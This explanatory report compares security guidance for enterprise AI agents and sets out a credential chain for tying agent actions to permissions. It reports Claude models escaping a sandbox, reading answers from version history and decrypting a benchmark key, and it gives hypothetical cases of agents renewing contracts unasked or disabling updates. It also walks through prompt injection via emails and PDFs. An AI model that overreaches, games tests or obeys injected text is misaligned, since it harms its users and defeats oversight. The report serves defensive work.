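# Security checklists for AI agents in companies: what they require and how well they are evidenced

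## What is an enterprise AI agent, and what can go wrong when it acts?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out with tools to reach a goal set by a person or another program. It can send an email, change a record or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for the user to act on. Companies now connect agents to their mailboxes, customer databases, code and payment systems. Governments, AI laboratories and industry bodies have published lists of security controls for doing so. These lists are written for readers who already know what an agent consists of and at which points a mistake or an attack can have real effects.

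The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. This discretion distinguishes an agent from ordinary payment software, which also acts on outside systems but follows a path its developers set beforehand. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input.

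### One invoice, step by step

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, uses the example of an agent that processes invoices. Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives by email. The harness, the software that links the model to its instructions, tools and working environment, combines the company's standing instructions, the task and the invoice into the text the model reads. The model then proposes a step, perhaps looking up the matching purchase order.

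The model needs a tool to look anything up. A tool is a function or service that the model can call through the harness. Here the tool works through a connector, an integration that lets an agent read from or act on another system, such as a mailbox or a purchasing database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents find and call tools and data sources. The database accepts only requests with a valid credential, usually an access token, which lets its holder use a service within stated limits and for a stated time. The database returns the purchase order, the harness adds it to the model's text, and the model proposes another step. A few turns later, the agent calls the payment system.

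The agent runs on a laptop, on a server or in a container (a walled-off compartment on a server), and this environment determines which files and network addresses it can reach. Anthropic points out that the same agent can access different data, with different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside the company network than on a personal phone. OpenAI states that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. The harness does not isolate the agent by itself, so installing a well-known agent product does not guarantee isolation.

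The word "harness" is ambiguous, though. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, such as a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. The model may fail to follow this rule if it exists only as text given to the model, whereas an expense system that rejects unconfirmed submissions enforces it whatever the model does. A product description may not make clear which of these is in place.

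### The subscription renewal

In OpenAI's example, the invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on that service, so the agent tries to renew it. Company policy may well allow the vendor and the amount, but renewal is outside the task because it commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

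An employee in the same position recognises that the renewal is a new commitment and takes it to someone with the authority to decide. Conventional software stops because renewing a subscription falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal serves its goal and attempt the payment. Fixed software does not look for ways to keep invoice processing running, but an agent may, at software speed and without an employee's sense of what the job covers. This difference is real, even though OpenAI's comparison is somewhat generous to employees, who sometimes renew things they should have asked about, and assumes that the conventional software's developers wrote narrow rules.

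The payment in the story can pass every technical check. The credential is valid, the connector works, the vendor is on the approved list and the sum is below the limit. But the company has no check on whether the payment belongs to the agent's task. OpenAI proposes task-scoped authority, which is permission that covers only what one assigned task needs and ends with that task, and an approval step that the agent does not control. Routine invoices then go through, and new commitments go to a person for approval. This only works if someone has defined the task tightly enough. "Pay the approved invoices in this queue" excludes the renewal, while "keep invoice processing running" arguably includes it.

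A well-trained agent might stop on its own. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude is submitting travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. Anthropic trains for this by putting the model in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing, and reports that Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* states that model-level measures shape what an agent tends to do without changing what it is able to do.

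### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Unlike the renewal, prompt injection involves an attacker, who hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward recent messages to an outside address, which a vulnerable model may follow. A supplier, or someone posing as one, could attack the invoice agent in the same way by adding a line of white text to a PDF saying that the bank details have changed.

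The weakness comes from how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a hacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they receive instructions and outside content as one run of text and predict what comes next. They have no built-in way to distinguish the recruiter's instruction to score a CV from a hidden sentence in the CV telling them to approve the candidate. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to real instructions or by marking outside content as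 data, but David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its powers for a person who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing data was lost.

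According to Hardy, the compiler had some authority from the user and some from its own installation, and no way to keep the two apart. No single line of code was wrong. He preferred to fix this by making the program present a specific permission for each file it wrote to, using its own for the statistics and one supplied by the user for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not have supplied one.

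Like the compiler, an agent serves two parties, but its problem is harder to fix. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output in separate pieces of code, so an engineer could attach a different permission to each. In the invoice agent, one model takes in both the company's instructions and the supplier's text and makes a single decision from them. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants the safeguards outside them. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If the rule were applied strictly, an agent that had just read a supplier's invoice could do only what the supplier could do, which is submit an invoice. Another component would have to release the money. Few companies buying an invoice agent will want it to be that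 limited. In David C's view, those that give it more privileges should assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools.

An agent can also become a confused deputy without hidden text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent with broad write access for installing security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. These actions look legitimate in the audit log because a trusted agent carried them out, which delays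 detection. Both scenarios are hypothetical illustrations of the mechanism and do not indicate how often it happens.

### Stolen credentials, and overreach with no attacker

Agents identify themselves to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens. An attacker who steals a token can call the payment system directly under the agent's name, bypassing any caution the developer trained into the model. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the practices that let attackers steal these credentials: leaving keys unchanged for long periods, sharing one key among several agents, and storing keys badly. NIST counts weaknesses in authentication among the risks that agents share with other software, and because credential theft is an old problem, the remedies are mature. Anthropic describes one remedy, which is to keep credentials out of the closed-off environment where the agent runs, so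 that nobody can steal them from there, whether through a user's carelessness, unexpected model behaviour or an outside attack.

Overreach happens when an agent exceeds its task with no attacker present, as in the subscription renewal. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. Overreach can also result from simple error. In a post on a classifier that blocks risky actions, Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test resource, or wrongly assume that a branch of code is their own.

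There is some first-hand evidence of overreach, although it comes from a developer's account of its own models. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. The company does not give a rate for any of these. It also reports that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions, including routes nobody had thought to forbid, which is a reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem.

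Other lists categorize the causes differently. NIST adds models in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor, and Anthropic treats harmful requests from the agent's own users as a separate category. When choosing controls, it is useful to know which causes each one addresses. Neither a filter that detects injected instructions nor better key storage would have prevented the renewal. A payment system that refuses new contracts without a manager's approval would have prevented it, and would also stop the same contract if it resulted from an injected instruction or a thief using the agent's token.

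### Blast radius

Security teams use "blast radius" to mean the harm an agent can still do with the enforced controls in place. OpenAI places it between two other measures, the reachable surface and the maximum completed effect. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before a person or an independent system has to make another decision.

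OpenAI illustrates the difference with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent has a broad reachable surface because it reads sensitive records and prepares external messages. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what it can send, but the agent has still read the records, and the data may leave through another route that the company permits. Approval therefore reduces the blast radius less than it appears to.

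The same exercise reveals an easily missed gap in the invoice agent's limits. With a cap of $5,000 per payment, the agent can still move $1 million by making 200 payments overnight, unless the company also caps the total or the number of payments. Such payments are consequential actions, meaning actions that are costly, regulated or hard to undo. Deletions and external messages usually qualify too. Disclosing information is among the worst of these actions because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

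Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with every new capability and permission. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now describes such access as routine. Anthropic calls the potential damage the "theoretical blast radius", which is closer to what OpenAI calls reach. A company comparing two suppliers' claims about blast radius therefore needs to know whether each figure accounts for controls.

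### What the company answers for, and what the provider does

Who sets these limits depends partly on who runs the agent. OpenAI distinguishes agents that a company runs on infrastructure it controls from agents that a provider runs on its own platform. When the company runs the agent, the model provider supplies the model's answers and processes the data the company sends, and the company is responsible for nearly everything else. When the provider runs the platform, it takes on part of the company's work.

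| | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and the environment it runs in | Company | Provider |
| Security of the service and separation from other customers | Company, on its own infrastructure | Mostly the provider |
| Credentials | Company | Provider protects those it stores or passes on; company limits and checks the access it grants |
| Who may use the agent, which data it reaches, what needs approval | Company | Company |

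Mixed arrangements are common, and a single task may cross between the company's systems and the provider's. OpenAI notes that a connector the company operates inside its own network remains the company's responsibility even when an agent on the provider's platform calls it. On the provider's side, the company may be able to configure a control but not inspect it, so it has to ask what evidence the provider can supply that the control works.

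This division is guidance from a company that sells agents, and a customer's contract may set different terms. It assigns the bottom row of the table to the customer under both arrangements. Anthropic similarly urges its customers to think carefully about which tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate divides the work among developers, vendors and operators, and tells organisations to write legal accountability and ownership of risk into their policies. Under any of these accounts, a provider can build the approval step that would have caught the subscription renewal, but the company has to decide that renewals need approval and turn the step on.

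## Who has published security checklists for agents, and what do they ask for?

Between December 2025 and October 2026, a community of security specialists, two groups of government agencies, an agent developer and a seller of identity software each published guidance on the risks and controls, which a company can use when deciding which approvals to turn on. NIST also summarised what companies and researchers wanted such guidance to contain. All of these documents are voluntary. They differ in their intended readers and in what their publishers sell, which explains some of their gaps.

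### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, an open community of security specialists, already maintained a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Its GenAI Security Project published a similar list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, on 9 December 2025. It describes the ten risks that the project considers most critical, with mitigations. These risks include hijacking of an agent's behaviour, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. The list is for people who build agents, people who defend them, and managers who decide whether to use them.

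The list took more than a year to draft. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) counted over 100 contributors from research, industry and companies that sell AI and security products. An expert review board, with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, then evaluated the list. The project fairly describes it as peer-reviewed, but expert review does not test whether the mitigations work when companies use them.

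Some of the people behind the list have a commercial interest in it. One of its leaders works at Tenable and a co-chair of the project's board is chief product officer at Exabeam, both security companies. HUMAN, another security firm, used its endorsement of the list to recommend its own product for governing agents. Such firms' involvement is useful because they see attacks that most companies never see, but they also gain when the ten risks include one that their product addresses.

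With a list of risks, unlike a list of controls, the reader starts from a threat and looks up what to do about it. One control, such as a separate identity for each agent, can help against several threats. This format suits a team working out how someone might attack its invoice agent, but a team checking whether its existing controls are complete has to rearrange the material first.

### The six agencies' guide

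*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, has a wider scope. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies wrote it for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, with separate guidance for developers, vendors and operators of agents. They sort the risks into five categories.

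- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. One example is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.
- Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets the system up. In the agencies' scenario, a support agent checks permissions once, at start-up. An attacker who later takes over its scheduling component can keep using the old permissions, and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.
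- Behaviour risks cover an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, misleads its operators or follows an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. A small fault in how agents hand work to one another can make them replan over and over until the system runs short of resources, while later agents accept the invented output of earlier ones as fact.
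- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish which component caused an outcome, as when several agents together approve a wrong payment and each keeps its own partial log.

The categories overlap. The agencies place the patching agent that deleted firewall logs at an insider's request under behaviour, but it could delete them only because the company had given it broad write access. A company should therefore not manage the five categories separately, with a different owner for each.

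The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend more than 100 practices, grouped by whether a company is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. Some are ordinary security measures, such as keeping permissions to a minimum. Others are more demanding, such as cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. Apart from an appendix listing what to have in place before introducing agents, the agencies do not rank the practices. A small company that can't assign a team to work through them, as a large bank can, has to choose its own starting point.

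The guide has no legal force. The agencies describe its contents as general material, tell readers to seek professional advice in any important matter, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. They also advise companies to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than build a separate security regime for AI.

### What NIST collected, and what it has published since

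NIST's report 800-5 is often grouped with these guides, but it summarizes opinions. In January 2026 NIST asked developers, companies and researchers about the security of agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, with answers due by 9 March. It asked which controls exist, how mature they are and how widely companies have adopted them. NIST (2026) said at the time that the answers would inform later work on voluntary guidelines.

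Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported the results in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats holds back adoption. They also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted government to provide implementation guidance, standards and help with sharing information. None of this binds companies. The respondents were organisations that chose to write in, and many had products to sell.

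Scott Wallsten and Sarah Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington research group, went through the same filings independently. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count over 80 substantive comments. The most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents and should not create a new one. The requests that recurred most often were for:

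- an identity for each agent, with credentials of limited scope
- minimum permissions for tools and for running code
- a layer of fixed rules outside the model
- monitoring while the agent runs, with a way to roll back what it did
- human oversight that increases with the stakes
- standard ways of assessing agents, and an agent-specific supplement to existing frameworks.

Many of the filings reflect what the companies behind them sell, though their ideas may still be good. Okta, which sells identity software, asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domains. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, warned of an agent that commits its company to a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint. Anthropic and Microsoft made a point with less obvious commercial value, that the US government's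 existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access it legitimately holds.

Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary, flexible guidance. Cybersecurity Dive reported that TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted practical guidance and real-world testing in line with existing frameworks. BSA, a software industry group, told NIST that fixed policies are hard to enforce because of how agents switch between tools. This is a fair technical objection to a simple checklist, since a rule written for one tool may not cover what an agent can do with two.

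NIST has since moved from collecting opinions towards issuing advice. In February 2026 it began a programme to promote industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" incidents. An executive order tells federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Members of a NIST consortium that works on monitoring and containing agents commented on the practices.

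The October document covers five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Its measures include minimum access, a strict list of permitted network destinations, and a way to terminate an agent quickly. The six agencies' guide came out five months earlier, and two agencies helped write both, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* presents the October document as the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents.

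It is also written for a narrower audience, mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the three agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They define control incidents to include significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. If hidden text in a supplier's PDF makes an invoice agent pay a fraudster, that is an ordinary security incident but not a control incident under this definition.

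A co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, objects to this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He points out that the practices call for monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but leave out the identities and access tokens that a deployed agent works through. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission matters to anyone who uses the document for an office deployment.

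NIST plans to update its existing guidance and issue new recommendations on agents, monitoring and supply chains, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In May, NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents, and its report on the meeting lists containing agents and revoking their credentials as areas that need more attention.

### Two companies' lists

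OpenAI published *Agent security in the enterprise* in August 2026 for chief information security officers and other technical decision-makers. It is about as long as the agencies' guide but easier to act on, because OpenAI picks out a few things to do first. OpenAI sets out five principles: treat agents as identifiable actors, limit their authority to the task, assume what they read is untrustworthy, enforce limits and observe actions, and plan the deployment. OpenAI cites NIST, Google and OWASP but names no outside reviewers.

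Near the end comes a page of seven first actions, which OpenAI offers as a way of deciding which agents are ready for production or wider use:

1. Keep an inventory of agents, with an owner, a business purpose, and the systems, data and actions each can reach.
2. Rank them by the harm each could do, including what it can complete before anyone else makes a decision.
3. Before giving an agent more reach, write down how it could fail or suffer abuse and which actions need approval.
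4. Give it only the access and time its task needs, with an independent check before it sends money, changes records or contacts customers.
5. Test the safeguards with malicious instructions and improper tool calls.
6. Review the agent again when its tools, data, autonomy or environment change.
7. Make sure that the security team can see who authorised an action and what changed, and can stop unsafe work.

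In the body of the guide, OpenAI asks for a distinct identity for each agent and a control on the network destinations it can reach, but this page omits both. The fifth action in the original also calls for proof that responders can stop the agent "or" revoke its access, although OpenAI explains two pages earlier that these are separate operations and that a response has to cover both. A security chief who reads only this checklist would get a weaker set of controls than OpenAI recommends.

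Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, published a shorter document, the *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist*, in February 2026. For agents a company is building, Okta asks the company to verify the person behind each session, store access tokens in a vault, let an agent retrieve only what its user may see, and have a person approve sensitive operations. For agents across the whole company, it asks the company to search for unregistered agents, give each agent an entry in the user directory, review access regularly, and withdraw sessions and tokens immediately when someone detects a threat.

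Okta's checklist has "compliance" in its title, but it refers to technical login standards and not to any law or regulation. Okta states at the end that the material is not legal, security or compliance advice. The checklist also matches every item to a capability of a "unified identity platform", the kind of product Okta sells. The items are sensible, and most also appear in the agencies' guide, but they cover only the parts of agent security that identity software can handle.

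### Five controls compared

The table below compares the three guides that tell companies how to run agents. A fourth column shows the most common requests in the filings to NIST. "Required" means that the source explicitly asks for the control, though nobody can enforce the request. "Qualified" means that it asks for part of the control. OWASP arranges its advice by risk and the October practices address AI laboratories first, so neither fits this comparison.

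| Control | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | OpenAI | Okta | Filings, per Wallsten and Oh Lam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Required: own keys or certificate, and an entry in a registry | Required: an identity distinct from any employee's | Required: unique identifier, owner and purpose | Required: identity with scoped credentials |
| Connectors | Required: approved list of tools and versions | Required: inventory of approved capabilities, with review of changes | Qualified: limited permissions and stored tokens, but no approved list of connectors | Required: minimum permissions for tools |
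| Outbound limits | Qualified: human approval for network egress and high-impact actions, but no list of permitted destinations | Required: blocks on unapproved destinations, and independent checks on consequential actions | Qualified: approval for sensitive operations, but no network limits | Qualified: fixed rules and human oversight, but no specific network limits |
| Telemetry | Required: full logs that agents cannot alter | Required: a minimum set of records for each action | Qualified: audit trail for approvals, and logs for investigating threats | Required: monitoring while the agent runs |
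| Emergency stop | Qualified: live interruption and automatic pauses, but no single stop procedure | Required: ability to halt a task or runtime, and separately revoke access | Absent: revokes sessions and tokens, but does not halt the agent | Absent: rollback, and revocation in some filings |

Identity is the only control that every checklist in the table requires. It also has the most established products, and companies already manage identities for staff and servers, so it is an easy requirement to include. The emergency stop has the weakest support. Okta's "universal logout" would cut the invoice agent off from the payment system, but the agent could continue any work that does not need a login.

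Documents with the same mark can set different standards. Okta's document and the one from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners both count as requiring a managed identity. Okta gives the example of replacing privileged credentials every 90 days, while the Directorate and its partners want credentials that expire when the job is complete. On Okta's schedule, a thief who stole a key the day after it was issued could use it for almost three months if nobody noticed.

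The columns are also not independent, because the organizations behind them have read and advised one another. The six agencies refer readers to OWASP for a catalogue of threats. OpenAI cites both OWASP's list and NIST's summary, and OpenAI and Okta each submitted comments to NIST. NIST had a representative on OWASP's review board, and CISA co-wrote both sets of government guidance. The agreement still has some value, because it shows that specialists with different commercial interests can accept the same broad set of controls. But it is weaker evidence than if several groups had reached the same answer on their own, and it doesn't show whether the controls reduce harm.

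### Voluntary lists can still bind

Nobody can fine a company merely for ignoring one of these documents. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that this may not matter much, because voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. If NIST publishes a standard for agents, they expect courts to use it as a measure of reasonable care in negligence suits, government buyers to put it in their contracts, and insurers to consult it when deciding whom to cover. They cite no case involving an agent in which this has already happened.

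If they are right, the choice of wording has commercial consequences. Several firms want NIST to build on their own approach to agent identity, and the firm whose design became the default would have a lasting advantage over competitors who had to adapt to it. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance which assumes the resources of a large cloud company could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam are more concerned about what happens once NIST picks a design than about one firm writing the rules for everyone else. They do not think any firm is close to doing that, since the filings come from businesses at many layers of the market.

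### Which tasks should a company give to an agent?

The documents differ most on how much to entrust to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write in their introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". OpenAI expects companies to start with a clearly defined purpose and limited access, then consider expanding what an agent can do as they gain evidence that the limits work.

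The difference affects ordinary office work. In OpenAI's example, an agent that summarises customer cases has to read sensitive records. Read literally, the agencies' guidance would rule this agent out whatever controls the company used. OpenAI would allow it if the company limits what the agent can read and send. It is less clear whether the agencies would allow the invoice agent, because they do not define "low-risk". They do advise companies to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and a payment to a stranger is at least hard to reverse.

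The agencies base their case on the claim that an agent's security is nearly impossible to validate reliably. Security tools for agents have gaps, and the relevant standards are immature. Small changes in wording can alter the result of a security test, and an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. The agencies also remind companies that they have alternatives to agents, including dropping a low-value process altogether. Researchers at Princeton made a related argument to NIST. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the researchers put the reliability critical infrastructure needs at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and contrasted this with today's agents. If the lower figure means success on each task, an agent that handled 200 invoices a night would still get one wrong about every five nights.

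OpenAI argues that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can discourage adoption or push people towards ungoverned alternatives. For example, an employee who cannot use the approved agent on customer records may paste them into an unapproved one. Okta offers some support for this in its checklist, where it claims that 91% of organisations already use autonomous agents and nearly half lack formal oversight. The figures come from Okta's own report, and Okta sells products to address the problem, but if they are even roughly right, many companies already use agents, often without formal oversight.

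The agencies and OpenAI disagree less than the word "only" in the agencies' introduction suggests. The agencies also recommend phased deployment, with progressively more access and autonomy. They describe how to approve high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any, and in their conclusion they write of "beginning with" low-risk tasks. In its notice about the guide, CISA tells organisations not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, but does not repeat the low-risk rule. OpenAI wants companies to approve any new authority before granting it, keep monitoring and recovery in place, and rehearse their incident response before allowing broad autonomy.

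OpenAI and the agencies still differ over what needs to improve before an agent is given more to do. For OpenAI, a company's own experience with a deployment can be enough. The agencies call for caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards have matured, which no single company can bring about.

Each side's advice suits its own interests, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. OpenAI earns money when companies use agents more, and its guide leaves responsibility for the outcome with the person or organisation that deployed the agent. The agencies are responsible for national security and critical infrastructure. They would be criticised after a serious breach at a power company, but they don't lose the hours of work that an agent could have saved.

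How far a company can trust OpenAI's approach depends on the kind of limit. A company can confirm that its payment system refuses transfers above $5,000 by attempting one, and the result holds whichever model is behind the request. That is a reasonable basis for letting the agent handle more invoices, as long as someone has also capped the total. The agencies' doubts matter more where safety depends on the agent's judgement, such as recognising that a renewal is a new commitment. They matter most for sensitive data. Because disclosure can't be undone, a period of good behaviour is a weaker reason to let an agent read customers' medical records than to let it pay more bills.

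## How can each action be tied to an identity and a permission?

A payment system can block transfers above $5,000 without identifying who requested them. But to block a subscription renewal while allowing an ordinary invoice, it must be able to identify which agent sent the request, which employee the agent is working for, and what that employee asked it to do. Agent identity, the only control that all the checklists compared above require, provides only part of this information, and the permission sent with each request must provide the rest.

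OpenAI describes a chain of credentials for this purpose, each narrower than the one before. Its description is general, so the example below adds fields from published standards, along with invented names and numbers.

### One payment, from sign-in to log

Maya works in accounts payable and wants the invoice agent to pay the day's approved invoices. One of them, invoice 4471, is for $3,200 owed to a paper supplier.

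Maya signs in through the company's single sign-on. The identity provider, which checks her password and second factor, issues a sign-in token, a short signed file with an identifier for Maya, the application it is meant for and an expiry time. Any system with the provider's public key can confirm that the provider issued the token and that nobody has altered it. The token does not authorize the agent to make payments.

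The company then has to verify the identity of the agent's software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines how to give identities to running pieces of software (called workloads). SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, inspects the running process from outside, for example to see which container it came from and which system account it runs under. If the details match an entry that the company registered beforehand, SPIRE issues the process a short-lived identity document and renews it automatically. The company stores no password for the agent, so nobody can copy one from a configuration file.

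The harness presents both credentials to the company's authorisation server, which issues credentials for other systems. The server checks that Maya may start this kind of task and that this agent may carry it out, then issues a task token. According to OpenAI, this token ties the task to the person who started it and the software running it, and can include the permitted purpose and scope. The token's only use is to obtain narrower credentials, and the payment system does not accept it.

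When the model proposes paying invoice 4471, the harness sends the task token back to the authorisation server and asks for a credential for the payment system. The server compares the request with the task and issues a credential that works only for this payment and expires after five minutes. If the model had proposed renewing the document-signing subscription, the server would have found no matching invoice and refused. OpenAI considers it an advantage of this exchange that the company can decide whether to allow an action before a usable credential exists.

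| Credential | Whom it names | What it permits | Where it works | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in token | `sub` (subject): Maya | Nothing; it confirms her sign-in | The agent application | 1 hour |
| Workload identity | `sub`: `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent` | Nothing; it confirms which software is running | The authorisation server | 1 hour |
| Task token | `sub`: Maya; `act` (actor): the invoice agent | Task 881: approved invoices in today's queue, up to $5,000 each and $40,000 in total | The authorisation server | 2 hours |
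| Payment credential | `sub`: Maya; `act`: the invoice agent | `scope`: create a payment; `authorization_details`: task 881, invoice 4471, $3,200, the supplier's account on file | The payment system | 5 minutes |

The harness attaches the payment credential to the request and the model never sees it, so hidden instructions in an invoice can't make the model disclose it. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the text the model works on.

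The payment system itself verifies the credential's signature and expiry time, confirms that the credential is for the payment system and not for the mailbox, and compares the payment with the invoice number, amount and account in the credential. It also applies its own rules, such as the $5,000 cap, so it can catch a mistake by the authorisation server.

The payment system then logs the result. OpenAI's minimum record includes the person, the agent, the task, the action, its destination, any approvals, and what changed. If the authorisation server, the harness and the payment system all record task number 881, an investigator can join their logs and trace the payment back to Maya's sign-in.

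### Published standards and an unfinished draft

Most of this chain uses OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that gives software limited access to another service without sharing the user's password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, describes OAuth as the main method MCP uses to authorise agents. A company that connects its agents through MCP may therefore already have some of what the chain requires.

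The exchange follows an OAuth extension called Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published in 2020. The software sends a token for the person (`subject_token`). It can also send one for itself (`actor_token`) and specify the service it needs to reach. The extension allows either delegation, where the new token names both Maya and the agent, as in the table, or impersonation, where it names only Maya and doesn't show the payment system that an agent was involved. A supplier can therefore support Token Exchange and still produce logs that don't show the agent.

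If the invoice agent hands part of its work to another agent, the `act` field can list the whole series of actors. But under the extension, services should base access decisions only on the person and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. The extension also doesn't reduce permissions at each handover, so the company's authorisation server has to do that. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to carry a task's limits along such a chain.

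Token Exchange has no field for a task or a spending limit either. The payment credential specifies these using `authorization_details`, from another OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests. NIST explains that the extension's designers were responding to the coarse, fixed permissions in ordinary access tokens. `authorization_details` can specify a payee and an amount, whereas an ordinary token might just permit "payments". But the payment system has to be able to read those details, and many can't.

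*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an Internet-Draft by Kasselman and others, tries to describe how these pieces should fit together for agents, but it is not a standard. OpenAI cites version 03 and labels it an active individual draft and a work in progress. Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF without the IETF endorsing it, and a draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it. Even a supplier that follows this draft may have to change its product when the text changes. A buyer learns more by asking which published OAuth extensions the product supports, and whether its tokens identify the agent as well as the employee.

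### Three shortcuts

Few companies start with the full chain. NIST acknowledges that putting a fixed key in the agent's settings is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. Such an API key is a long password for software. It does not prove who is using it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. NIST finds these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If five agents share one key, the log records which key was used for a payment, but not which agent made it. Replacing a stolen key interrupts all five agents, which gives the company a reason to delay.

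Giving the agent an employee's full login causes different problems. NIST describes this as a common pattern, especially when an agent runs on someone's own computer under that person's account. The invoice agent could then do anything Maya can, which might include reading personnel files or approving her team's expenses. The log would record all of the agent's actions under Maya's name, so if a payment were disputed, it would be hard to show whether she or the agent had made it. NIST also warns that an agent can get a login by asking the user for one through an MCP feature for requesting extra information. The protocol's documentation tells developers not to use that feature for sensitive information.

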